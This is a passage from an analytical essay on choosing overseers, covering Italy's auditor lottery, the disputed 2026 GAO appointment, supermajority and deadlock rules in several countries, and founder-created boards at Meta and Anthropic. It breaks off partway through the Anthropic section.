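Researchers ran Gujarat's lottery on a few hundred plants, while Italy passed a law requiring more than 6,000 municipalities to have their auditors chosen by lot. The national government changed the appointment rule in August 2011, when it was worried about local finances during the European debt crisis. Draws began in December 2012, and each town switched when its existing auditor's three-year term ran out, some almost at once and others as late as 2015.

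This staggered start made it possible to measure the effect. The expiry dates went back to historical accidents, and mayors could not change them. Vannutelli therefore compared towns that had switched with towns that were still waiting, using 5,603 municipalities and the years 2007 to 2015. The estimated effect of the lottery is

(change in towns that switched) − (change in towns still waiting)

The comparison cancels out anything that affected all towns alike, such as a national tax change. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, and Vannutelli found no sign that they were diverging beforehand.

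The lottery broke up many close relationships. Reappointment for a second term fell from 57 per cent of cases to 1 per cent. Before the reform almost a third of auditors lived in the town they audited, and 7 per cent shared a surname with a local politician. Both figures fell to about 1 per cent. The average journey from the auditor's home town grew from 17 minutes to more than an hour.

Towns' finances then improved. Debt repayments rose by 9 per cent. The net surplus, which excludes interest payments and transfers from other levels of government, rose by 8 per cent, or about 16 euros per inhabitant. Both effects appeared in the first year and lasted for the auditor's whole term.

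The extra money came from property tax rather than spending cuts. Revenue from the tax on homes that their owners do not live in rose by more than 20 per cent, or over 30 euros per inhabitant. Tax rates hardly changed, so towns must have been taxing property that had previously escaped. The increase was larger where more buildings had been missing from the tax records. Mayors seem to have tolerated some tax evasion for political reasons until an outsider checked the budget.

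Property tax is better evidence than the debt figure that mayors changed their conduct. New borrowing also rose, by over 22 per cent, and Vannutelli thinks that towns probably used some of it to replace older loans that carried higher interest rates.

The true effect may be larger than these estimates. Towns that were still waiting to switch, but were close to towns that had, improved about 60 per cent as much as the towns that had switched. Vannutelli attributes this to deterrence. If that is right, these waiting towns were already responding to the reform, which narrowed the measured gap between the two groups.

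In December 2019, during negotiations with the national government over budget measures, large municipalities regained part of the power they had lost. They could again choose the head of their audit boards, which have three members in towns with more than 15,000 inhabitants.

### New people, distance or incentives?

The lottery changed who became an auditor, how close they were to the town and what they could hope to gain from the mayor. Vannutelli found signs that all three changes mattered.

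Towns with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants could draw either someone new to municipal auditing or someone who had done it before. Most of the improvement in these towns came where the draw produced a newcomer. The newcomers were experienced accountants, about 55 years old on average, who had spent as long in accounting as the others. Larger towns also improved, though they could draw only people with earlier municipal appointments, so newcomers cannot fully explain the improvement.

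The gains were also concentrated in towns whose new auditor lived at least an hour away. Vannutelli's 2024 version, *Selecting monitors in multi-layered organizations*, reports larger effects where the auditor had fewer connections to the town.

The evidence on incentives comes from comparing outgoing auditors. First-term auditors had much more to gain from pleasing the mayor than second-term auditors, because they could still hope for renewal. Replacing a first-term auditor did more good than replacing a second-term one, as we would expect if the hope of renewal had made auditors lenient. Vannutelli calls this evidence suggestive.

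Evidence from before the reform also suggests that letting mayors choose their auditors was harmful. Mayors served five-year terms and auditors three-year terms, so a new mayor often inherited the previous mayor's auditor. Towns ran larger deficits and repaid less debt in years when the mayor had chosen the current auditor. The lottery's effect on the net surplus was about twice as large as the effect of inheriting an auditor, and its effect on debt repayments was over four times as large.

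### An opposite result from the same reform

Barone and colleagues, in a Trinity College Dublin working paper, studied the same lottery and found that towns' reported finances got worse. Budget surpluses fell, and towns were more likely to meet the official criteria for financial distress. They found no effect on their third measure, interest payments as a share of revenue.

They still regard the reform as a success. In their view, auditors who wanted reappointment had let towns present flattering accounts, and the new auditors put a stop to it. They support this with Benford's law, which predicts how often each digit d comes first in many naturally occurring sets of numbers:

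P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's pattern, about 30 per cent of such numbers should begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with 9. People who invent figures tend to miss this pattern. After the reform, accounts in central and southern Italy moved closer to it, but there was no effect across the whole country. A gap between the accounts and the pattern is only indirect evidence of fraud.

The two studies could both be partly right, because a reported surplus is the true surplus plus any exaggeration. In a made-up example, a town reports a surplus of 50 euros per inhabitant when its true surplus is 30. A new auditor removes the exaggeration and also gets the town to raise its true surplus by 16. The town now reports 46, which looks like a decline even though its finances have improved. In Gujarat, the rechecks made it possible to separate honest reporting from real improvement. The Italian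 studies have no such rechecks and rely mainly on what the towns reported.

Vannutelli's data show signs of both effects. Towns were supposed to declare and repay debts from spending that their budgets had not authorised. After the draw, these repayments rose in towns that had never declared such debts before and fell in towns that had. Vannutelli interprets this as the first group starting to admit debts it had hidden, and the second doing less unauthorised spending.

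But the studies also differ in method, and here Vannutelli has the stronger case. Barone and colleagues included towns in Italy's five special-status regions, where the reform did not apply. Those regions set their own fiscal rules, so their towns' finances could have diverged from the rest for other reasons. Vannutelli repeated the Dublin analysis and concluded that including these regions was the most likely cause of the disagreement. More honest bookkeeping also doesn't easily explain the rise in property tax revenue, since a stricter auditor would more likely reduce a town's reported income than increase it.

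### Local knowledge

A lottery can replace an auditor who knows the town well with one who has never been there. The new auditor may miss faults that the old one would find, but has fewer friends there to protect. Vannutelli reports in the latest summary of the Italian study that the lottery helped most where the risk of capture was highest, but that its effects also increased with the auditor's expertise. This suggests a trade-off between bias and information.

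In Italy, the reduction in bias seems to have outweighed the loss of information on average, since the towns that drew a distant auditor did better. Towns with healthier finances to begin with had less to gain, so their net surplus improved about half as much as in the other towns, and their debt repayments about a quarter as much. These figures give little sign that the lottery harmed well-run towns. But they cover only performance that appears in a budget, and a local auditor's advice may have had value elsewhere.

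Some jobs need more local knowledge than others. Measuring pollution requires much the same equipment and procedure at every plant. Accounts take time to learn, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for longer than a year. Suppose an auditor needs ten days to learn a town's books and 20 days for each annual audit. With a new draw every year, auditors spend a third of their working time learning the books. With a three-year term, they spend a seventh (10 days out of 70). But a longer term also gives the auditor and the mayor more time to become friends.

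Distance is also a practical problem. In Italy, about a fifth of the people drawn first turned the job down, and the length of the journey was the best predictor of refusal. Fewer than 3 per cent of municipalities needed a second draw, because a reserve usually accepted. Refusals were unrelated to the state of a town's finances. This is reassuring, because if good auditors had avoided towns in trouble, the lottery would have failed where it was most needed.

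### Poor matches and weak pools

A simple lottery could assign a beginner to audit a large city. Minimum qualifications reduce this risk, and some evidence suggests that qualifications matter. Schelker (2009), in *Auditor Expertise*, found that American states that require their auditor to hold a professional degree have lower debt, lower spending and better credit ratings. States that manage money carefully may also be more likely to adopt such a rule, so the requirement may explain only part of these differences.

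Eligibility requirements can bring back the problem the lottery was meant to solve. Italy's larger towns could draw only auditors who had already held municipal appointments, which in the first years of the reform meant people whom mayors had chosen. Since newcomers did better in the small towns, the rule may have excluded some of the people who would have helped most. A requirement based on years in the profession, or on an examination, would test competence without requiring that a mayor had once chosen the candidate.

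A lottery also does not in itself improve the pool of auditors, so the outcome depends heavily on who controls admission. If 20 of 100 auditors are lenient or incompetent, each draw has a 20 per cent chance of selecting one of them. An official who finds pretexts to exclude 50 of the other 80 doubles that chance to 40 per cent. The draw itself could still be fair and public, and nobody watching it would notice anything wrong. Published admission criteria and a right of appeal would make such exclusions harder.

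The people who recheck auditors' work need similar protection. In Gujarat, they came from engineering colleges that never audited the plants in the study, so they were not competing with the auditors for clients. But the experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that rechecking staff could start to collude with auditors over a longer period.

Italy had many qualified people to draw from. More than 150,000 accountants were authorised to work as auditors. When the lottery began, almost 14,000 who had never been municipal auditors joined the list, making up around 60 per cent of the new pool. A lottery would be much less useful in a field with only four competent firms. An overseen party would draw the same firm again one time in four on average, and could get to know all four within a few years. Each firm would also have reason to stay on good terms with a party that might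 buy other services from it between draws.

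## Appointment by parliaments and independent commissions

A lottery works for posts that many people could fill. But a country has only one chief auditor, the job takes unusual experience, and a poor draw could last ten years or more, so somebody usually has to choose. Murphy and De Vrieze generally prefer parliaments for this, because their members represent the whole population and answer to it at elections. But in most parliamentary systems the government being overseen controls a majority of the seats, as Italian mayors did on their councils. It can therefore choose its overseer alone unless the rules let someone else block the choice.

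### From vacancy to oath

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal spending for Congress, lost its permanent head in December 2025 and still had no successor in early December 2026. The search for a successor shows who can delay an appointment and who can bypass the people meant to control it.

Gene Dodaro's 15-year term as comptroller general, the head of GAO, ended on 29 December 2025. Orice Williams Brown has been acting comptroller general since 30 December. Neither the president nor Congress picked Brown, because the law requires the comptroller general to designate an acting head from GAO's own staff, who has full powers until the Senate confirms a successor, according to GAO's web page *Comptroller General*. Brown had been GAO's chief operating officer and had more than thirty years' experience there, according to Roll Call's *GAO chief’s pending exit tees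 up battle for a successor* (2025).

The president cannot name the acting head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO). CREW's *The changing of GAO's guard*, an explainer from a government ethics group, argues that this rule lets GAO keep investigating without fear of reprisal. If presidents could name the acting head, they could get a friendly auditor by not nominating a permanent head.

Under a 1980 law, a commission of ten members of Congress must then recommend at least three people to the president. The ten are the Speaker of the House, the Senate's president pro tempore, both parties' leaders in each chamber, and the chairs and senior opposition members of two oversight committees. After Dodaro left, the commission never met. *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026) reports that on a Wednesday afternoon in November 2026, Republican staff of the Senate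 committee that handles the nomination asked some Democratic offices for names by eight the next morning. The committee's chairman, Rand Paul, replied to critics that Democrats had known about the vacancy for months and that each party had sent in its own list last time.

The president made a nomination without the commission's shortlist. Dodaro and David Walker, both former comptrollers general, and the economist Steve Hanke argue in *To appoint the next comptroller general of the United States* (Dodaro, 2026) that the law requires the commission to act, but they concede that it does not expressly make the president choose from the commission's list. According to the Senate report on the 1980 bill, a president could choose someone not on the list but should give it "great weight".

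On 16 November, President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office, to head GAO. GAO had repeatedly accused the administration of unlawfully withholding money that Congress had voted to spend. Krawzak's *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* (2026) calls the choice of a top budget office official unprecedented. Ueland told senators that he would not be "a stooge" or "a lackey". That may well be true, but the administration had still chosen one of its own staff to lead the agency that oversees it.

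Confirming a nominee to lead the GAO takes a majority of the Senate. The committee backed Eric Ueland by 8 votes to 7 on 1 December, with the parties on opposite sides (Bracken, 2026, *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*). The Senate saves time by confirming many nominees in a single vote, but one Republican, Thom Tillis, kept Ueland out of that group (Heckman, 2026, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*). By 4 December Tillis had also refused to let the Senate fast-track the nomination (Raw Story, 2026, *Trump snubbed again as outgoing GOP senator stalls 'nuclear' rush*). He complained that nobody had consulted the Democrats. One senator cannot defeat a nominee but can make a confirmation take up floor time. That time matters here because Democrats take control of the Senate in January, and the incoming committee chair plans to look for someone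 both parties can support.

The last step, the oath, is usually ceremonial, but a head of state can block an appointment by refusing to administer it. In 2015 Poland's outgoing parliament elected five judges to the Constitutional Tribunal, the court that reviews laws. The Tribunal held that three of those elections were valid. President Andrzej Duda never swore in those three judges, and instead swore in people whom the new parliament had elected to the same seats. In *Xero Flor v. Poland* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a panel that included one of these replacements was not a tribunal established by law. A country can reduce this risk by letting appointees take the oath before someone else if the head of state refuses to administer it.

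### Commissions that draw up the shortlist

The American commission agreed on a joint list in only one of its three searches. In 1981 it sent President Reagan eight names, and he nominated one of them, Charles Bowsher. After Bowsher left in 1996, the members could not agree, so each party sent President Clinton its own list. Clinton also had a list, and he chose Walker, who was on all three. In the most recent search, the commission interviewed some 20 candidates over two years and again produced two lists, both of which included Dodaro.

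In effect, each party had a veto, although the law gave it none. Presidents looked for a name that both parties had put forward, because they expected trouble if they chose anyone else. The process was slow, and the office had an acting head for more than two years before Walker's appointment and again before Dodaro's. The arrangement also depended on presidents and committee chairs following their predecessors' practice.

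A longer list makes it easier for the president to choose a lenient auditor, as mayors in Friuli Venezia Giulia can from the names drawn. If four of 20 qualified people would be lenient, a random list of eight, the number Reagan received, would include at least one of them 90 per cent of the time. A real commission doesn't pick at random, and members from the other party would try to keep the four off the list. But they may have to accept one in exchange for a candidate of their own. The 1980 law also lets a president ask for more names, and each request improves the odds of finding a lenient auditor.

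Missouri uses a stricter system for its senior judges. A commission sends the governor three names, and the governor must choose one within 60 days or the commission makes the choice itself. This gives the commission most of the power, so its membership matters. It consists of the chief justice, three lawyers elected by the bar and three citizens appointed by the governor.

A government can take over a commission by changing its membership. Until 2010, each party in Hungary's parliament had one seat on the committee that nominated constitutional judges, so no party could dominate it. The new governing majority kept the committee's name and formal task but gave parties seats in proportion to their strength in parliament, which gave the majority control of nominations.

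More than a dozen American organisations, from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, want Congress to remove the president from GAO appointments, according to Roll Call's *Interest groups say president should not pick next GAO chief* (2026). Congress kept presidential nomination in 1980 partly because GAO still had some executive functions, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that it may not exercise executive powers. Congress already chooses the Architect of the Capitol, who looks after its buildings, through a bipartisan congressional commission.

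The proposal would remove those being overseen from the formal appointment process. It would do less to limit the influence of a president whose party controls Congress, because the majority could still choose someone the president liked. The change would make little difference unless the commission needed votes from both parties.

### Four ways to divide the choice

In New Zealand, parliament chooses a few of the overseers, including the auditor-general and the ombudsman. They are called "Officers of Parliament", and a special parliamentary committee recommends whom to appoint. *Independent oversight institutions and regulatory agencies, and their relationship to parliament* (De Vrieze, 2019) lists the criteria for creating such an office. For example, the office must be a check on the arbitrary use of executive power, and parliament should create new ones only rarely.

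Italy's Constitutional Court has 15 judges. The country's president names five, parliament elects five, and the senior ordinary and administrative courts elect five.

| Office | Who finds candidates | Who puts a name forward | Who approves | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Comptroller and Auditor General | In recent practice, an open competition | The prime minister, with the agreement of the chair of the Public Accounts Committee | The House of Commons, by simple majority; the monarch then appoints | The prime minister, the committee chair or a Commons majority |
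| US Comptroller General | By law, a commission of ten members of Congress | The president | The Senate, by simple majority | The president or a Senate majority; one senator can cause delay |
| New Zealand's Officers of Parliament | The Officers of Parliament Committee | The same committee | The House of Representatives, by simple majority; the governor-general then appoints | The committee or a majority of the House |
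| Italian Constitutional Court | Each appointing body, for its own seats | Each appointing body | Nobody else; parliament's five need two-thirds of its members, or three-fifths from the fourth ballot | Each body for its own seats; in parliament, just over two-fifths of members |

In the UK, the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, protects the auditor more than the Commons vote does, because the governing party can normally win the vote. The chair comes from the opposition, and the prime minister can't nominate an auditor without the chair's agreement. But MPs of all parties elect the chair, so government MPs can help choose which opposition member holds this veto.

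New Zealand's committee seeks agreement across the parties, though the final vote needs only a simple majority. Like the American commission before 2026, the committee relies partly on habit.

Dividing seats among appointing bodies, unlike requiring them to agree on one person, limits each body's influence by limiting how many members it chooses. Each Italian judge may well feel loyal to one appointing body, but no body fills the eight seats needed for a majority. This protection fails if one party controls two of the bodies, which would let it fill ten seats. It's also weaker if one appointing body owes its position to another. South Korea's president, National Assembly and chief justice each choose three of the nine judges on its Constitutional Court, but the president also appoints the chief justice, with the Assembly's consent.

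### What the international standards ask for

National audit bodies adopted the Lima Declaration, the founding text on their independence, in 1977 through INTOSAI, their international association. The declaration calls for the constitution to guarantee the independence of the people who make an audit body's decisions, including in the procedure for removing them, but leaves the method of appointment to each country's constitutional structure.

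INTOSAI's Mexico Declaration of 2007 went further, calling for auditors to be appointed, reappointed and removed by a process that ensures their independence from the executive. It doesn't prescribe a particular process. Arguably, a president may nominate the auditor under this standard if the legislature is willing to reject the nominee. A country could also comply on paper by holding a parliamentary vote that the government always wins.

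The Paris Principles, which the UN General Assembly endorsed in 1993, say that appointments to national human rights institutions should bring in people from human rights groups, trade unions, professional associations and universities, as well as people with different religious and philosophical views. Government departments may take part only as advisers. The institutions' global alliance, GANHRI, reviews its member institutions against the Principles and favours widely advertised vacancies, broad consultation and selection criteria set in advance. A varied membership makes it harder for any one group to capture the institution, but it does not guarantee that anyone on the board can read a budget or run an investigation.

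The European Court of Human Rights considers how overseers are appointed in individual cases, many of them about secret surveillance. People usually can't complain about surveillance they don't know about, so the Court asks whether someone independent checks it for them. In *Klass v. Germany* (1978), it accepted a system overseen by a board of members of parliament, which included the opposition, and a commission that the board appointed after consulting the government.

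The European Court of Human Rights does not require parliaments to appoint overseers. In *Kennedy v. United Kingdom* (2010), it accepted a surveillance commissioner whom the prime minister had appointed from among current and former senior judges. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), it doubted the independence of prosecutors who supervised interceptions, partly because the prosecutor general appointed and dismissed them after consulting regional executives. It also objected that their other duties in criminal cases could lead them to approve interceptions for investigations in which their own office had an interest.

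Who appoints an overseer matters less when the overseer wants nothing further from the appointing body. The British prime minister heads the government that does the surveillance, so appointment by the prime minister is a weak safeguard on its own, but a retired judge has an established reputation and seldom needs another post. The prosecutors, by contrast, had careers ahead of them under the person who had appointed them.

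### Counting the votes

Whether a parliamentary vote restrains a government depends on how many votes the government already has. In a parliament of 100 seats where it holds 55, a simple majority takes 51 votes, so the government can choose alone. A two-thirds rule takes 67, and the government must find

67 − 55 = 12

more votes. A three-fifths rule takes 60, so it must find only five.

Those 12 votes may or may not come from the main opposition party. If one party holds all 45 opposition seats, its leaders have a veto. If the opposition consists of parties with 28, 12 and 5 seats, the government can make a deal with the party of 12 and ignore the other 33 members. It might offer that party a road in its region or a seat on another board. A two-thirds rule therefore requires the government to win some opposition votes, but not necessarily those of its strongest critics.

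The wording of the rule also matters, because two-thirds of all members is always 67 here, while two-thirds of the votes cast could be much less. If 18 opposition members boycott the session, which is a natural form of protest, only 82 people vote, and the government can make the appointment with its own 55 votes.

Parliament can also divide a board's seats among the parties. Suppose a board has nine seats. If parliament votes on each seat separately by simple majority, the government chooses all nine members. If it allocates them in proportion to party strength, the government might get five and the opposition four. Murphy and De Vrieze recommend the proportional method over majority rule.

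A proportional board guarantees the opposition seats, which a two-thirds rule does not. Under a two-thirds rule, the government and its partner party could fill all nine seats with people they are both comfortable with. The opposition's four members on a proportional board can't win a vote, but they have a strong incentive to look for faults and can publicize what they find. However, the government can more easily dismiss their findings as party politics. Where a single official leads the institution, there are no seats to share, so a supermajority or a veto has to limit the government's control over the appointment.

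### When the government has the votes anyway

A two-thirds rule gives no protection against a government with two-thirds of the seats, and an electoral system can give a government that many seats on a much smaller share of the vote. In Hungary's 2010 election, the alliance led by Fidesz won about 53 per cent of the party-list vote and 68 per cent of the seats. Parliament then elected László Domokos, until then a Fidesz member of parliament, to head the State Audit Office for 12 years. The rules already required two-thirds of the members to agree, but the governing alliance had enough seats to meet that requirement alone.

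Party background alone does not prove that an auditor is biased. Members of parliament can know a lot about public money, and some people become more independent once they have a secure post. But the rule was meant to spare the public from relying on such appointees being independent, and in 2010 it failed to do so.

A veto held by a specific opposition politician, as in the UK, is a better check on a government with a large majority. The chair of the Public Accounts Committee can refuse an appointment whether the government has 55 per cent of the seats or 70. However, if the veto was created by an ordinary law, a government with a big enough majority can usually change that law, and in the UK a simple majority in Parliament is enough. Putting the veto in a constitution helps only where amending the constitution takes more votes than the government has.

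### Deadlock

Stricter appointment rules make deadlock more common. Spain's General Council of the Judiciary appoints senior judges and handles judicial discipline, and its 20 members need three-fifths support in parliament. Their mandate expired in December 2018, but the two largest parties did not agree on new members until June 2024. The old council stayed on in the meantime, with reduced powers for much of that period.

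In such a dispute, each side compares the candidates with what it gets if there is no agreement. Suppose a government rates its own candidate at 10, a compromise candidate at 6 and the opposition's candidate at 1. If the sitting overseer, whom the government rates at 3, stays on during the deadlock, the government should accept the compromise. If the government can instead install an acting overseer whom it rates at 8, it should keep refusing. The rule for filling a temporary gap can therefore matter as much as the rule for a permanent appointment.

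Poland's search for an ombudsman shows how changing the rule that keeps an incumbent in office until a successor is appointed can affect the bargaining. Adam Bodnar's term ended in September 2020. His successor needed the approval of both chambers of parliament, which rival parties controlled. One candidate after another failed, and the rule kept Bodnar, whom the governing party disliked, in office. In April 2021 the Constitutional Tribunal struck the rule down, with effect three months later. The chambers agreed on Marcin Wiącek in July. The deadline may have forced the agreement, though the parties could have been close to one already.

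Some countries lower the required majority after several failed ballots, which can defeat the purpose of requiring a supermajority. If a two-thirds rule gives way to a simple majority after the third ballot, a government with 55 of 100 seats can appoint its candidate on the fourth without opposition votes. Italy lowers its threshold for constitutional judges only to three-fifths, so a government with 55 per cent of the seats still needs votes from other parties.

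Germany's two parliamentary chambers each elect half of the Constitutional Court's judges by a two-thirds majority. Under a reform of December 2024, if one chamber fails to fill a seat in time, the other may do so. This provides a way to break a deadlock without lowering the required majority, because a party that blocks candidates in one chamber risks a choice it likes less in the other. It works best where the balance of parties differs between the two chambers.

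### Sharing out the posts

Parties can also end a deadlock by dividing the vacancies among themselves. Italy's parliament left a seat on the Constitutional Court empty from November 2023. By the end of 2024, four of the five seats that parliament fills were vacant, which left the Court with 11 judges, the minimum it needs to sit. In February 2025 parliament filled all four at once. According to Italian press reports, the deal gave two seats to the governing parties' candidates, one to the opposition's and one to a candidate without a party label.

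A package like this is easier to agree on than a single appointment because each side gets something. But it also weakens scrutiny, because a party that objects to the other side's weak candidate may lose its own. The parties therefore have reason to approve one another's choices without looking closely. Candidates still need a supermajority, but winning one no longer shows that a broad majority thought each of them suitable.

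Austria formally divides the three seats on its Ombudsman Board among parties, with each of the three largest parties in the lower house nominating one member. At least one member is therefore nominated by a party outside the government, unless all three govern together. Smaller parties, and voters who support none of the three, have no nominee on the board.

The harm done by dividing an oversight board's seats between parties depends on what the board has to find. Suppose a board has three members from the government's party and two from the main opposition party. If a minister has wasted money, the two opposition members want to expose it, but if both parties have broken the rules on political donations, all five may prefer to leave the subject alone. Sharing the seats uses party rivalry to check the government, but a board also needs members whom no party has chosen to guard against what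 both parties want to hide.

### When parliament is the overseen party

Members of parliament have a conflict of interest when the overseer checks their expenses, assets or donations. Murphy and De Vrieze accept that such an overseer may need to report to someone other than parliament. They are much more wary of putting an anti-corruption agency under the prime minister or president, a common remedy when members of parliament are themselves suspects. In less democratic countries, leaders use anti-corruption work as an excuse to pursue their opponents.

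The UK tried a compromise after the 2009 scandal over MPs' expenses. The House of Commons still votes on the members of the Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority, which now sets and polices those expenses, but candidates must first be selected on merit through an open competition. This lets MPs reject a candidate who seems too strict but makes it hard for them to put a friend forward instead.

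Professional associations can also choose some overseers. An accountants' association may know better than any minister who is a good auditor, but it also has an interest in how strictly accountants are inspected. Murphy and De Vrieze want boards chosen this way to include lay members, so that they do not simply serve the profession.

### Does the method of selection change results?

Most of the evidence so far concerns who got a post, and little of it covers what they did there. *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (2003), by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate, tests how the method of selection affects decisions. In some American states, voters elect the commissioners who regulate electricity prices, while in most others the governor appoints them. Besley and Coate compared the two to see which is better for consumers.

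Their theory concerns what voters can express with a single vote. Suppose 10 voters in 100 have a financial stake in the power company and vote on that alone. The other 90 would like cheaper electricity but choose a governor based on other issues, such as taxes or schools, and they split evenly, 45 to 45. A candidate for governor who promises commissioners friendly to the company gains the 10 votes and loses none. The rival has the same incentive, so whoever wins is likely to appoint such commissioners. If voters elect the commissioner separately, electricity prices are the main issue, and the candidate who promises lower bills could win by 90 votes to 10.

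Besley and Coate then compared electricity prices across states over several decades, controlling for other differences, and found that households paid less where voters elected the commissioners. The finding fits the theory and suggests that who chooses an overseer can affect what the overseer does, even when nobody offers a bribe or threatens dismissal.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Italy's auditor lottery. Few states changed their method during the period, so the study mostly compares different states rather than the same state before and after a reform. Many of the states that elect commissioners are in the South and on the Great Plains, where fuel costs and politics also differ from the rest of the country. Statistical controls can adjust only for differences that researchers know about and can measure.

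Lower prices are not always better. A commissioner who wants to win the next election may hold bills down by refusing to let the company recover the cost of new lines, which may lead to power cuts later. Candidates also need money for their campaigns, and the regulated company may want to supply it.

The result may not hold for auditors. The theory does apply when a parliament chooses the auditor, because few voters will change their vote over that choice, so a government risks little by picking someone lenient. But direct election might not solve this, because voters can't tell from a clean audit report whether the auditor was thorough, whereas customers see the price of electricity on every bill. Public interviews of candidates, which Murphy and De Vrieze say are becoming more common in parliaments, are a more modest remedy. They let opposition members and journalists question a candidate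 before the vote, when a weak answer can still prevent the appointment.

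## Appointment by founders and self-renewing boards

Companies, charities and universities sometimes set up an overseer that no law requires. Parliament then has no say in who sits on it. Typically the founder writes a charter, names the first members and lets them choose their own successors, which creates a self-renewing board.

A royal charter of 1769 named twelve trustees of Dartmouth College in New Hampshire and let them fill vacancies themselves. In 1816 the state legislature tried to take control by rewriting the charter. It raised the number of trustees to 21, let the governor and council appoint the extra nine, and added a board of overseers that could veto the trustees' main decisions. The trustees sued, and in 1819 the US Supreme Court ruled that the charter was a contract that the state could not change on its own. Many legislatures then began reserving the right to amend new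 charters.

### What a founder gives up

Once members choose their own successors, the founder can no longer replace a troublesome member with a friendlier one. Members who find fault with the founder therefore have much less reason to fear losing their seats.

The founder's first choices can still shape the board for decades. Suppose a founder picks six lenient members and three strict ones, and the board fills vacancies by majority vote. The lenient members have enough votes to fill every vacancy with another lenient member. If they do, all nine members will be lenient once the three strict ones have retired, without any further action by the founder. If new members needed seven votes, the strict minority could block such choices, but the board could deadlock, as parliaments do.

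Self-renewal also preserves the founder's mistakes. A member who seemed lenient may turn strict once secure in the post, and the founder cannot undo the choice. Real board members also change their minds and care what outsiders think, so the drift is probably slower than in the example.

Even after the founder gives up the power to appoint overseers, it may be able to amend the charter, cut off funding or withhold documents. It also decides at the outset what the overseers may rule on.

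### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board to review its decisions to remove posts or leave them up. The members are outsiders, including law professors, journalists and former politicians.

When the company, then called Facebook, planned the board in 2019, it considered how to find members without choosing them all itself. An independent selection committee would not have solved the problem, because someone would have had to select the committee. In *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019), Facebook called this "the recurring problem of selecting a board to select a board," decided to name a small first group itself, and accepted feedback that it should not name the entire board alone.

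Facebook's *Welcoming the Oversight Board* (2020) describes how the company chose four co-chairs, who then worked with it to select 16 more members. Facebook therefore had a say in all of the first 20. Sharing the choice was a real concession, but a candidate whom Facebook strongly disliked had little chance of being selected.

Under the Oversight Board's (2023) charter, a committee of board members selects later members, and the trustees formally appoint them. Meta still helped select new members until the first ones had completed their terms. Meta then withdrew, and the board announced that it would be solely responsible for all future selections. By then the board had also decided that 26 members were enough, although Facebook had originally planned for 40. The bylaws that the Oversight Board (2025) published in June 2025 still provide for a membership committee.

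Meta funds the board through a trust, so it does not pay members directly. Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019) explains that the trust reviews the board's annual budget, runs its payroll, and formally appoints and removes members. The trust has at least three individual trustees and a professional trust company. It also owns the separate company that employs the board's staff, according to the Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed*. Under the charter, the trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content.

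Facebook promised the Oversight Board's trust $130 million in 2019, which it expected to last about six years, and added $150 million in 2022 after renaming itself Meta. Meta cannot take this money back, so it cannot punish an unwelcome ruling by cutting the board's current budget. But the money will eventually run out, and only Meta is likely to replace it. The board will therefore still depend on Meta in the long run, unless the trust receives an endowment large enough to support the board from its returns.

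Amending the charter requires the approval of Meta, a majority of the individual trustees and a majority of the board. This protects the board's existing powers, but it lets Meta refuse to extend them.

Facebook's Oversight Board has often ruled against the company. It published its first five decisions in January 2021 and overturned Facebook in four of them. That May it upheld Donald Trump's suspension but rejected its indefinite length, and Facebook changed it to two years. So members whom a founder helped to choose can rule against that founder, at least when they have secure posts and publish their reasons.

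Most of these rulings have little effect on Meta, however. The company must follow them on individual posts, but it can reject the board's advice on broader policy. In 2023 the board ordered Meta to take down a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, a much bigger decision than whether to remove any single post, and the board could only criticise the way Meta had made it.

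When the board launched, Facebook (now Meta) said it expected criticism of the board's membership and would not always agree with its decisions. The company has since disagreed with some of them. Critics have a stronger argument about the board's remit, which the company set before the board had any members who could object.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the directors, who supervise management. The trust does not inspect the company's models, so it is mainly an appointing body, and the board is the overseer.

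The trust gets this power from a special share that carries no right to profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator before the sale, describes the intended members as "financially disinterested trustees". They should therefore have less to lose than an ordinary shareholder if a director they elect votes to delay a profitable model.

Anthropic chose the first five trustees. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), existing trustees now appoint new ones by majority vote and must give a committee of the company's board advance notice. Anthropic said when announcing an earlier appointment that the trustees select new members in consultation with the company. Notice and consultation give management a chance to object before the trustees make an appointment, but not the power to veto it.

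Trustees serve one-year terms and can stay on indefinitely, so each depends on colleagues for renewal. Only one of the original five, the chair Neil Buddy Shah, remained when Anthropic filed its S-1. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the other trustees at that point as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. Most of Anthropic's own first choices had therefore left within about three years, much faster than in the nine-member example, though we can't tell whether their successors see the company differently.

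The empty seat had belonged to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Cuéllar left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that the prospect of such a job influenced Cuéllar's work as a trustee. But the remaining trustees now know that Anthropic may hire one of them, which weakens the claim that they have nothing to gain from the company. Barring trustees from working for Anthropic for a few years after they leave the trust would largely remove this doubt.

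### Four seats out of seven

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and can generally remove them. Zinner notes that filling one of the four seats requires additional approval.

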